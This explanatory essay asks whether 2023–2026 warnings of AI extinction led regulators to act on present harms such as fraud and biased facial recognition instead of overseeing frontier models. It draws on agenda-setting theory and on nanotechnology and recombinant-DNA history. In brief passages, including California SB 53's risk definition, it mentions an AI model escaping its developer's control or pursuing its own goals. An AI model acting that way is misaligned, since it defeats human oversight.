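# Do warnings of catastrophic AI risk turn regulators toward near-term harms?

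## What does it mean to say that warnings redirect regulators?

Since 2023, the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. An extinction warning is any public statement that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or cause a catastrophe on a comparable scale. People disagree about whether these warnings are correct, and also about how they affect governments. Many critics hold that talk of extinction draws officials away from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud, discrimination and injury to children. The rival view is that the warnings prompt officials to act on AI in general, and that officials then go after the harms they already have the power to punish, while rules for the most capable systems lag behind.

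The argument took its present shape in the spring of 2023, around two short documents.

### The two warnings of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was the first of these warnings. The institute, a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published it on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest AI model on public sale. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. It also asked policymakers for, at a minimum, new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research,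 and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

The letter covers more than its reputation suggests. It asks about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization", and it does not use the word extinction. Several of its demands would also apply to ordinary harms. The same is true of the policy brief that followed on 12 April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023). Its seven recommendations, as listed in Stein-Perlman's *FLI report* (2023), include liability for harm that AI causes and standards for handling AI-generated content. Either would apply to a voice-cloning scam as readily as to a runaway AI system. When critics accused the institute of ignoring present harms, it replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it had backed action on several of them, including US measures against misleading claims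 about AI.

More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May, and over 30,000 eventually did, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The best-known signatories were scientists and public figures: Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI was one of the few heads of an AI developer on the institute's list of prominent signatories, which does not include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Signatories did not all mean the same thing by signing. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the experts' motives, leaves open whether they agreed with the text, and the institute conceded that some signatories had hedged.

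Company heads joined the warnings two months later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and US Representative Ted Lieu had also signed, but Meta's leaders had not.

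The second group's sentence contains no request to governments beyond the word "priority". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, institutions and an effort like the one to prevent nuclear war, but he proposed no particular rule. The release also calls it crucial to deal with the harms people already feel. So the 2023 warning with the most detailed demands had few company heads behind it, while the one that the company heads signed left officials to decide how to respond. Later warnings from the same people have been more specific. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Amodei's long essay of January 2026 pairs the danger with requests for safety research, transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China.

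### Kinds of harm, and who can act on them

Near-term harm is damage that AI is already doing or is about to do, such as a faked video of an event that never happened. Bristow and colleagues object to the phrase, with some reason. They point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make people who care about them sound short-sighted. They also find "long-term" misleading, because a failure to control AI could do serious damage within a decade. The phrase "near-term" is worth keeping only in the plain sense defined here.

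Some near-term harms are also legible, meaning that an agency can bring a case because there are identifiable victims, evidence and a law that fits. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition easily met these conditions, whereas an anonymous faked video made abroad often does not. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer protection and competition, alleged in federal court that Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and that it produced thousands of false matches. According to the complaint, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or accused them in front of friends and family, and false alerts were more likely in stores in largely Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

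Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or of a lasting loss of human control, whether people misuse AI or AI systems act on their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes between catastrophes humanity could recover from and existential ones it could not. This distinction matters less for studying regulators, because the same rules tend to cover both. The standard example is a model that gives expert help to someone building a biological weapon. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crimes committed without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's control. That threshold is far below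 extinction, since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people.

The same law, SB 53, is a good example of frontier oversight, which means rules, tests and reporting duties aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and SB 53 covers those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with revenues above $500 million a year must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. By default, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of these duties apply before anyone is harmed, whereas in a case like Rite Aid's the FTC began with people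 the company had already wronged.

Both kinds of rule can coexist. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sector rules in areas such as housing and consumer protection, with each regulator doing the work it does best. Any need to choose between the two kinds of rule would come from limits on time, money, political will or legal power, not from the design of the rules.

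A US agency such as the FTC has a jurisdiction, the set of matters on which a statute lets it act. Within that jurisdiction, it can open investigations, bring cases and, in some areas, write rules without new permission. A congressional committee can summon witnesses, hold hearings and draft bills, but it cannot penalise a company. When Altman testified to a Senate panel in May 2023, the senators could at most produce a record and a proposal, which both houses would then have had to pass.

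An executive order is a formal directive from the president to people in the executive branch, according to Good Authority's *Executive orders and their cousins*, and it must rest on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. It cannot make new law, according to The Conference Board's *Types of Presidential Actions*, and a later order, a statute or a court can undo it. In 1990, President Bush could ban financial dealings with Iraq by order only because a 1977 statute let him. A president alarmed about extinction can therefore tell agencies to hurry and tell them what to study, but cannot give them a power over frontier models that no statute contains.

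### Two claims that point in opposite directions

The distraction claim is that extinction warnings reduce attention to near-term harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest causal account of it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass only so many laws in a year, and that researchers and funders have limits too. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention concentrates on the same issues. In their view, if officials make extinction a global priority, surveillance, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers have to wait. One of the four is a vice president at Google, so the claim does not come only from the industry's opponents.

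Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a related argument in reply to the May statement, saying that the present risks are more urgent and that the industry leaders who signed it were calling for rules that would entrench their own power. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further, treating the warnings as a deliberate tactic for escaping regulation.

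The weak point in this argument is its assumption that, because attention is limited, any attention given to AI catastrophe must be taken from near-term harms. An official who spends more time on AI catastrophe may take that time from farm policy, or from nothing in particular, and may become more interested in chatbots that defraud pensioners. Richards and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that talk of rogue superintelligence could be useful because it draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worry that it may backfire.

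The redirection claim, which starts from that concession, is that extinction warnings lead regulators to act on near-term harms instead of catastrophic risk. On this account, warnings put AI on the agenda, the set of problems to which officials are seriously attending. Officials then look for something they can do and bring the case that fits an existing law. Meanwhile, frontier oversight, which usually needs a new statute, stalls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the second half of this story from a campaigner's point of view. It argues that concrete harms close to home move voters and then legislators, and that extinction moves them least.

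The two claims cannot both be right about the same agency over the same period, because an agency distracted by warnings does less about near-term harms such as fraud and discrimination than it otherwise would, while a redirected one does more. The claims also differ on frontier models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis that sets out the distraction argument premise by premise, includes the premise that political leaders aim their legislative proposals at potential future AI, which ought to mean more frontier oversight. If the redirection claim is right, there should be little such oversight.

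Crossing the two questions gives four possible outcomes:

| | Near-term action rises | Near-term action does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier oversight rises | Spillover: attention to one AI risk raises attention to the others | Distraction claim: catastrophic risk crowds out present harms |
| Frontier oversight does not rise | Redirection claim: officials act on the harms they can already police | No effect on action: much talk, few cases or rules |

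Some arguments described as distraction arguments belong in the bottom right-hand cell. Kayser-Bril's is one, since he says the executives wanted to escape the rules on present harms and ended up with voluntary commitments instead of binding ones. His claim is about escaping regulation altogether, so evidence that California now regulates frontier models would count against it, but not against the version in Richards and colleagues. Lazar and colleagues instead expected frontier rules that the companies would welcome.

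"Rises" in the table has to mean rises compared with what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose an agency brought four AI cases in 2022 and ten in 2024. If it would have brought fifteen in 2024 had nobody mentioned extinction, the warnings led to five fewer cases, and the distraction claim is right even though the count went up. If it would have brought five, the warnings led to five more. The raw numbers are the same either way, so they can't show which effect the warnings had.

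### What would count as evidence

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers three questions about each effect that critics allege: whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms. Causation is the hardest to establish, and for a government action it requires looking at when the action came, what officials said prompted it, which legal power they used, and what they would have done anyway.

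The Rite Aid case shows why timing alone is weak evidence that warnings redirect regulators. The FTC announced the settlement on 19 December 2023, less than seven months after the May statement, but the conduct had ended by 2020. The agency's announcement linked the case to its own warning earlier that year about the misuse of biometric information, and did not mention extinction. The legal basis also predated the statement. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* identifies it as Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, together with a 2010 settlement with the same company. The case is a good example of a legible harm, but the FTC would very probably have brought it even if nobody had signed the statement, so it is almost worthless as evidence of redirection.

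An official's stated reason is better evidence, when it is available. The Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had used the March letter to press member states for faster progress on its global principles for AI ethics. If so, UNESCO used a warning about losing control of civilization to promote a general ethics framework, which is close to what the redirection claim predicts. However, the institute wrote the letter itself, and its report describes only an appeal to governments. Stated reasons can also hide a warning's influence, since an official may be privately alarmed by it but cite only the statute.

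Regulators would use their existing powers whether or not warnings had redirected them, so the use of an existing power is not evidence either way. A new power is better evidence. If legislators write a new statute on chatbots and children and cite the warnings of AI executives as a reason, then the warnings had some influence.

It's hard to tell what regulators would have done without the warnings, especially in the spring of 2023. In the same week as the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to stop new releases of GPT models. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, had also signed the letter. The letter may have helped to produce the complaint, but it's more likely that GPT-4 prompted both. The rapid spread of chatbots frightened scientists, gave fraudsters new tools and led many people to write to regulators, all at once, so it also contributed to any later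 rise in enforcement. The best available way to isolate the effect of the warnings is to compare the FTC's later enforcement on AI with its record before March 2023, with its enforcement on harms unrelated to AI, and with the actions of governments that heard the same warnings but had different laws.

Attention (speeches, hearings and reports) is also different from action (cases, rules and budgets). *Regulating AI* (2026) measures attention. It compares the reports of US state legislative committees with research on how people use computers, and finds that 27% of the reports mention overreliance on AI in decisions, while none discusses AI systems pursuing goals of their own, a topic in 48% of the research. The count is only a rough proxy even for attention, and it cannot show whether any state then passed a law. Kayser-Bril's best evidence also concerns attention. In September 2023 Ursula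 von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the May statement in a speech, whereas a 2021 Commission document had not listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The speech shows that extinction had reached the top of the European agenda. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, but that is distraction only if the attention to extinction caused the push, and he shows only that one followed the other.

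The distraction claim is about attention and the redirection claim is about action, so there could be evidence for both at once, a possibility that both sides tend to miss. For example, a legislature could spend its hearings on extinction while agencies brought many fraud cases. Studies of individual readers cannot settle whether this happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that experiments in which extinction stories left people's concern for present harms intact count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions and their agendas.

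Finally, it matters who gives the warnings. Both claims are chiefly about the heads of AI companies, who have something to sell and easy access to officials, but many other people give the same warnings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also shows that Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence against the idea that the warnings are a corporate ploy, which is the idea Alexander disputes. It is not evidence against the distraction claim, because a sincere warning can distract officials just as a cynical one can.

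The effect of company heads' warnings is harder to isolate when other people issue warnings at the same time. Company heads and independent scientists both signed the May 2023 statement. In September 2026, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei and Altman called for slower development days after two former Anthropic researchers went public with their own fears. In such cases, timing cannot show which warning an official was answering, and the best clue is whose words the official repeats.

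## Why might a warning about extinction lead to action on something else?

What an official does after repeating a warning about extinction in a speech depends on staff, legal powers and whatever else is competing for attention that month. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how governments move from concern to action, mostly on pollution, poverty and nuclear power. Their work explains fairly well how alarm about one danger can lead to action on another, although the main studies were not written with AI in mind.

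### How a problem reaches an agenda

Officials face many more problems than they have time and money for, so, as *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) notes, only some reach a government's agenda. According to *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005), lobbyists, scientists and agencies give officials so much information that sorting it is harder than finding it. Governments ignore some signals for years and then give others more weight than they deserve, so policy changes in bursts.

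A small circle of specialists often runs an area of policy and disregards information that doesn't fit its idea of the job. Officials who saw pesticides as a way to grow more food, for example, once ignored the environmental damage. When outsiders start paying attention, the circle can lose control and policy can change very quickly. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, give nuclear power as an example. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous.

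*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) argues that media attention and framing influence which body decides an issue, and with what result. If an extinction warning makes AI a concern across government, consumer agencies, privacy regulators and education departments will each take it up with the tools they already have, which may not include any for preventing extinction.

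John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* contains the best-known account of how policy tools get matched to problems. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three streams that flow more or less independently. The problem stream holds the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream holds ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have worked out, and the politics stream holds things like elections and the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, and for a short period someone can join the three. Kingdon used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who put time, energy and money into joining them.

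In Kingdon's account, a solution often exists before the problem becomes urgent. He built on a 1972 model by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described organisations as places where people look for problems that their existing solutions could solve. A privacy bill drafted in 2019 can therefore advance during a window that a warning about extinction opened in 2023, if its sponsor can persuade colleagues that both are about AI. Kingdon also thought that a window on one subject makes a window on a related subject more likely.

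Kingdon's framework is flexible enough to fit almost any sequence of events after the fact. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 that were described in their abstracts as applying it. Critics complain that researchers use its terms to mean different things. The framework is a good guide to what might have happened after the 2023 warnings, but its fit with events is weak evidence that its explanation is correct.

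In a 1972 essay, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length, Anthony Downs described five stages in the life of a public problem. At first, experts worry while the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that government can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines, and in the last, prolonged stage the problem gets only occasional attention. Downs added that institutions and programmes created at the height of the alarm almost always survive it, and that parts of a faded problem can later become attached to whichever problem is dominant.

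Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting to watch. These conditions fit AI bias in hiring quite well but extinction badly, because extinction threatens everyone and nobody has suffered from it yet. His essay is therefore more useful for understanding what remains after alarm fades than for predicting how long alarm about extinction will last.

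B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the cycle on the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, abolished or replaced an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, 67% of the changes in environmental bodies came in the 1970s. The peaks fell during or just after the period of greatest public concern. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, organisational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

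This supports Downs's claim that a short alarm can have long effects on what government does. But Peters and Hogwood accept that a government can reorganise without changing policy, and we can't tell from their count whether a body set up because of one fear spent its time on another.

### Blame, and what comes to mind

Officials also need an account of who or what caused a problem. Deborah Stone set out this idea in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, a 1989 article that reappears as Stone (2022). The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four types. In an accidental story, nature or luck is to blame. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly did harm, like a cigarette company that knew what its product did. In a mechanical story, a person acts through something else, such as a machine that works as designed. In an inadvertent story, a person means well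 or is careless, and the harm is a side effect. Stone argued that a story with a culprit gives government someone to stop and also identifies who should stop them.

A scammer who clones a voice fits the intentional story. Extinction through loss of control is usually an inadvertent story, in which developers build something they cannot manage. The company heads' warnings are unusual because the people giving them would also cause the harm. Regulators therefore have possible culprits, which ought to help frontier oversight, but those people haven't caused the harm yet, and most law enforcement starts with something a person has done.

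In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain how such fears spread through a society. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. When some people express a worry, others who know little about the matter reasonably take their cue from them, and still others go along to win approval or avoid criticism. Each new voice makes the worry seem more plausible to the next listener. Activists, companies and officials can all set off such a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein's main examples are scares that they think did damage, such as the one over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, but they also say that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

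Nobody has a memory of human extinction, so someone who believes AI is dangerous and tries to think of an example is more likely to come up with a faked video or a chatbot that harmed a teenager. A cascade that began with extinction could therefore leave voters and legislators most worried about something else. This argument is an inference from Kuran and Sunstein's theory, not one they made, but it gives the redirection claim a psychological basis as well as an institutional one.

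Near-term grievances can also help a warning about extinction spread, as seems to have happened with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies the cascade idea to his post, which drew more than 100 million views. A very similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg partly explains the difference by noting that polls had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, so Coxon was speaking to people who were already angry about AI for more local reasons. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict data centers over the summer, so his warning can't have caused those steps. Lichtenberg also points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as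 a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

### Does one issue push out another?

A simple objection to all this is that if attention is limited, more of it for one issue must mean less for another. Jian-Hua Zhu put this idea into a mathematical model in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). Zhu argued that the public agenda has a limited carrying capacity, so issues gain space on it at one another's expense. The psychologist Elke Weber applied a similar idea to emotion and called it the finite pool of worry. In one of her examples, farmers in Argentina who became more worried about the climate became less worried about politics, although the political risk had not changed.

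When Zhu fitted the model to data on three issues of the day, some issues competed with each other for attention, while in other cases attention to one issue drew attention to another but not the reverse. Competition has remained part of Zhu's work since then. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a notice from the research centre that Zhu directs in Hong Kong, links the 1992 paper to later work on social media and a study of the US public agenda over sixty years.

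The Covid-19 pandemic was a harsh test of the finite pool of worry, and worry did not behave as the theory predicts. Darrick Evensen and colleagues, who surveyed people in Britain before and during the pandemic, found that concern about climate change held up. A team that included Weber herself found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not worry about it less. Attention does appear to be limited, then, while worry may not be. This difference is important for the distraction claim, which Richards and colleagues base on the limited time of legislators and researchers. (Experiments on extinction stories and public concern belong to the next section.)

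Two topics seem to compete most strongly when they could fill the same place in the same story. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, media attention to the government's failings fell as attention to the ferry's owner rose, and vice versa. Editors and readers were choosing whom to blame for one disaster. AI fraud and AI catastrophe can compete in the same way when a committee is choosing five witnesses for its one hearing on AI, but they need not compete when it is choosing between a hearing on AI and a hearing on shipping.

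Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argue in *AIDS in the 1980s* that issues rise and fall by competing for attention, so it's a mistake to choose between the cycle and competition theories. On that view, the zero-sum theory is right about the agenda as a whole but doesn't predict which issues lose attention.

### From warning to enforcement

The redirection claim depends on five steps, any of which can fail. A warning moves AI as a whole up the agenda, and each public body asks what it can do. The statutes it works under cover deception and privacy but not extinction, and its cases need victims and proof. Success in those cases earns it credit, so it brings more of them.

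A warning about extinction draws attention to AI as a whole only if officials treat AI as one subject. They often do, because an official who asks for a briefing on AI after reading about extinction will also hear about fraud and hiring software. But a government could assign catastrophic risk to a special unit, which would increase mentions of extinction and leave other officials' work largely unchanged. If warnings do draw attention to AI as a whole, AI should start appearing in the work of bodies with no responsibility for catastrophe, such as housing departments and bank supervisors, soon after the warnings and sooner than the spread of chatbots alone would explain.

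Bodies that take up AI rarely ask which AI risk is the most serious. An agency head who expects a legislator to ask what the agency is doing about AI needs an answer within weeks, and the quickest answer is something the agency already does. The agency won't respond this way if it decides that AI is outside its remit, or if the politicians it answers to tell it to leave the industry alone. Otherwise, a run of task forces, requests for comment and announcements that existing law applies to AI should follow. Announcements by bodies that had never discussed AI before are much stronger evidence of this effect than announcements by bodies already working on AI.

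The law then narrows regulators' choices. The FTC can act against a company that lies about its AI product, but no general US statute forbids building a system that might kill everyone. The philosopher Huw Price makes a related point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). When engineers warned in 1986 that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle Challenger, institutions with the authority to weigh their advice existed, even though they got it badly wrong. Price wrote that no such institutions yet existed for AI. The law is less of an obstacle where officials have broad powers. A president, for example, may be able to stretch a statute on defence production or emergencies to cover frontier developers. It is even less of an obstacle where legislators have passed a law for the purpose, so officials in California, who have had SB 53 since 2025, can be expected to do more about catastrophic risk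 than officials in states with only consumer law. If they don't, something other than a lack of legal powers is holding regulators back.

Even a suitable statute may not help if it works like consumer protection, where an agency has to prove its case to a judge. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts an emergency room with a court. Doctors accept false alarms because they would rather treat many healthy people for a heart attack than send one real case home, while courts accept misses because they would rather let some guilty people go than convict an innocent one. Price argues that catastrophic risk needs the doctors' approach, because the worse the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. An agency that has to win in court must follow the courts' approach instead.

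The lack of victims and evidence stops being a problem when the law puts the burden on the developer, as it does on makers of medicines, who must show that a drug is safe before they sell it. It is also less of a problem when a duty is easy to check. California can prove that a company missed SB 53's deadline for reporting a safety incident without proving that its model was dangerous. A serious accident short of catastrophe would also supply victims and evidence. Without any of these, regulators would probably bring most cases where complainants and company records exist, and few over anonymous fakes made abroad, however much those alarm people.

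Finally, agencies must be rewarded for success. An agency can announce a settlement and cite it when asking for money, but it cannot point to a catastrophe that did not happen. However, a court may throw the cases out, or legislators may see them as a way of avoiding the larger question. If the prospect of credit drives the shift to near-term harms, we would expect officials questioned about extinction to answer with a list of consumer cases, and new staff to go to the units that bring them. Downs's point about institutions would then apply, because those staff will remain after the alarm has faded.

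Even if all five steps hold, they explain only why action on near-term harms would rise. The redirection claim is that regulators act on those harms *instead of* catastrophic risk, which requires the consumer cases to take away something that frontier oversight needed. That could be staff or legislative time, but it is most likely pressure to act, since voters and legislators who see government suing AI companies may conclude that the problem is being handled. Consumer cases could also help frontier oversight, for example if a lawyer who learns about AI on a fraud case becomes better at writing frontier rules. And frontier rules may stall for unrelated reasons, such as company lobbying, so there could be many consumer cases and few frontier rules without one causing the other. The clearest sign of a connection would be opponents of a frontier bill arguing that it is unnecessary because agencies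 are already using the powers they have.

### How attention can fall as a share and rise in total

Arguments about distraction often go wrong by considering only near-term harms' share of the attention to AI, and not how much attention AI gets in total. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI takes up 2% of all official attention before the warnings and 6% afterwards. Near-term harms fall from 80% of the attention to AI to 50%, because officials now spend half their time on AI discussing catastrophe. Yet near-term harms' share of all official attention nearly doubles, from 1.6% (80% of 2%) to 3% (50% of 6%).

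Near-term harms get more attention than before as long as they keep more than about 27% of the larger AI agenda. This break-even share is their old share multiplied by AI's old total and divided by its new total, or 80% × 2 ÷ 6. It depends heavily on how much AI grows. If AI had risen only to 3%, the break-even share would have been 53%, and a fall to 50% would have left near-term harms slightly worse off, at 1.5% instead of 1.6%.

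The fair comparison, though, is with what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose that ChatGPT and its rivals alone would have taken AI to 4% of attention, with near-term harms still at 80% of that:

| Invented figures | Before | After, with warnings | After, without warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a share of all official attention | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Near-term harms as a share of AI attention | 80% | 50% | 80% |
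| Near-term harms as a share of all attention | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Catastrophic risk as a share of all attention | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.8% |

Attention to near-term harms still rises from 1.6% to 3%, but it would have reached 3.2% without the warnings. The warnings have therefore reduced it by 0.2 points, and the distraction claim is right by a small margin. The break-even point has moved from 27% to 53%. Most of the dispute therefore depends on the share of attention AI would have had if no one had mentioned extinction, which nobody can observe. The more attention ChatGPT would have drawn without the warnings, the stronger the distraction claim.

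Catastrophic risk gains the most attention in the table, rising from 0.4% to 3%, and anyone who claims redirection has to explain this. If officials paid that much more attention to it and still did nothing about it, attention must turn into action at very different rates for the two kinds of harm. For example, if each point of attention to near-term harms yields ten enforcement cases, because the laws exist, and each point of attention to catastrophic risk yields none, cases would rise from 16 to 30 while frontier rules stayed at zero. Compared with the 4% baseline, however, the warnings would have reduced the number of cases slightly, from 32 to 30.

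More attention to AI also leaves less for other topics. In the example, everything other than AI falls from 98% of the agenda to 94%. If part of that drop comes from moving staff off ordinary telephone fraud, pensioners may end up better protected from cloned voices but less protected from other scams.

### Grey goo and recombinant DNA

Two older technologies went through a version of this before AI did, with different results.

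In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that if molecule-sized machines that copy themselves could one day be built, they might multiply out of control and consume the living world. This became known as the grey goo problem. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about swarms of tiny machines. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, although he later said he had never used the phrase. That June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, the country's leading bodies for science and engineering, to study nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre.

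Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, came out in July 2004. It discussed grey goo in an annex and found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. The authors were much more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, tiny loose particles that can be more toxic than the same chemical in larger pieces. They recommended that regulators treat chemicals in this form as new substances under existing British and European rules, that factories and laboratories limit releases, and that scientific advisers check nanoparticles before companies put them in products such as cosmetics. Five years later the European Union passed a cosmetics law that requires companies to label nano-ingredients.

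The fear that grey goo would destroy the living world probably helped to get the nanotechnology study commissioned, but it's harder to say that it produced the advice on nanoparticles. The case looks very much like redirection, because the fear put the whole field on the agenda and the resulting advice was about chemical safety under existing law. But the study set grey goo aside because the idea seemed far-fetched, not because there was no statute to deal with it. Drexler himself, writing with Chris Phoenix in 2004, said that useful molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines that could run wild, and that deliberate misuse was the greater worry. Toxicity was also already a concern for the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation in Canada, which had called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials partly on health grounds.

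Warnings about recombinant DNA led to action on the danger that scientists had warned about. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria, and some feared that bacteria carrying tumour virus genes or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, to write guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that experiments with a higher estimated danger should have stricter containment.

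The guidelines the NIH issued in June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, required riskier work to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and banned some experiments. All these measures addressed the hazard that had frightened the scientists.

Legal powers explain part of the contrast. The NIH had no statute on engineered organisms, but it funded the research and could make its grants conditional on following the guidelines. Private companies did not have to obey them, although many said they would. A federal committee concluded in 1977 that existing statutes did not clearly reach all of the research, and Congress considered more than a dozen bills over the next year or so but passed none. The scientists' alarm was the same for publicly funded and private laboratories, yet only the publicly funded ones were bound by the guidelines. That difference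 is better evidence for the importance of legal powers than any comparison between DNA and nanotechnology.

Lack of legal power can't be the whole explanation, though. In 1975 the people raising the alarm were already doing the experiments themselves, and hospitals and military laboratories knew how to contain dangerous microbes. In 2004 nobody was building self-replicating machines, so even a British regulator with unlimited power over grey goo would have had nothing to inspect. That is a simpler explanation for the absence of rules on grey goo, although lack of legal power can explain why rules on recombinant DNA stopped short of industry.

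Even the DNA case involved some redirection. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the programme and kept to laboratory safety, which the scientists there could do something about. In 1986, after companies had begun to bring engineered products to market, the US government decided to regulate them mainly under existing statutes for food, drugs and pesticides. By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines several times, as years of experiments passed without the feared accident.

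Frontier AI in 2023 had features of both cases. Like recombinant DNA, it already existed, a few known organisations were building it, and some of them were giving the warning. But private investors funded it, so no funding agency could attach conditions as the NIH had done. If the 1970s are a guide, that combination should lead to promises from companies and a series of failed bills. Governments should do better where they have some other hold over developers, for example by being a large customer, controlling the chips developers need, or passing a new statute like California's.

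## Do extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms in the press and among the public?

In 2023, critics were sure that extinction warnings were displacing concern about AI's present harms. Few of them offered evidence, and theories of agenda-setting can't predict which issue will lose attention when a new one arrives. Researchers have since tested the claim using survey respondents, search records and thousands of news articles.

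### The case that warnings distract

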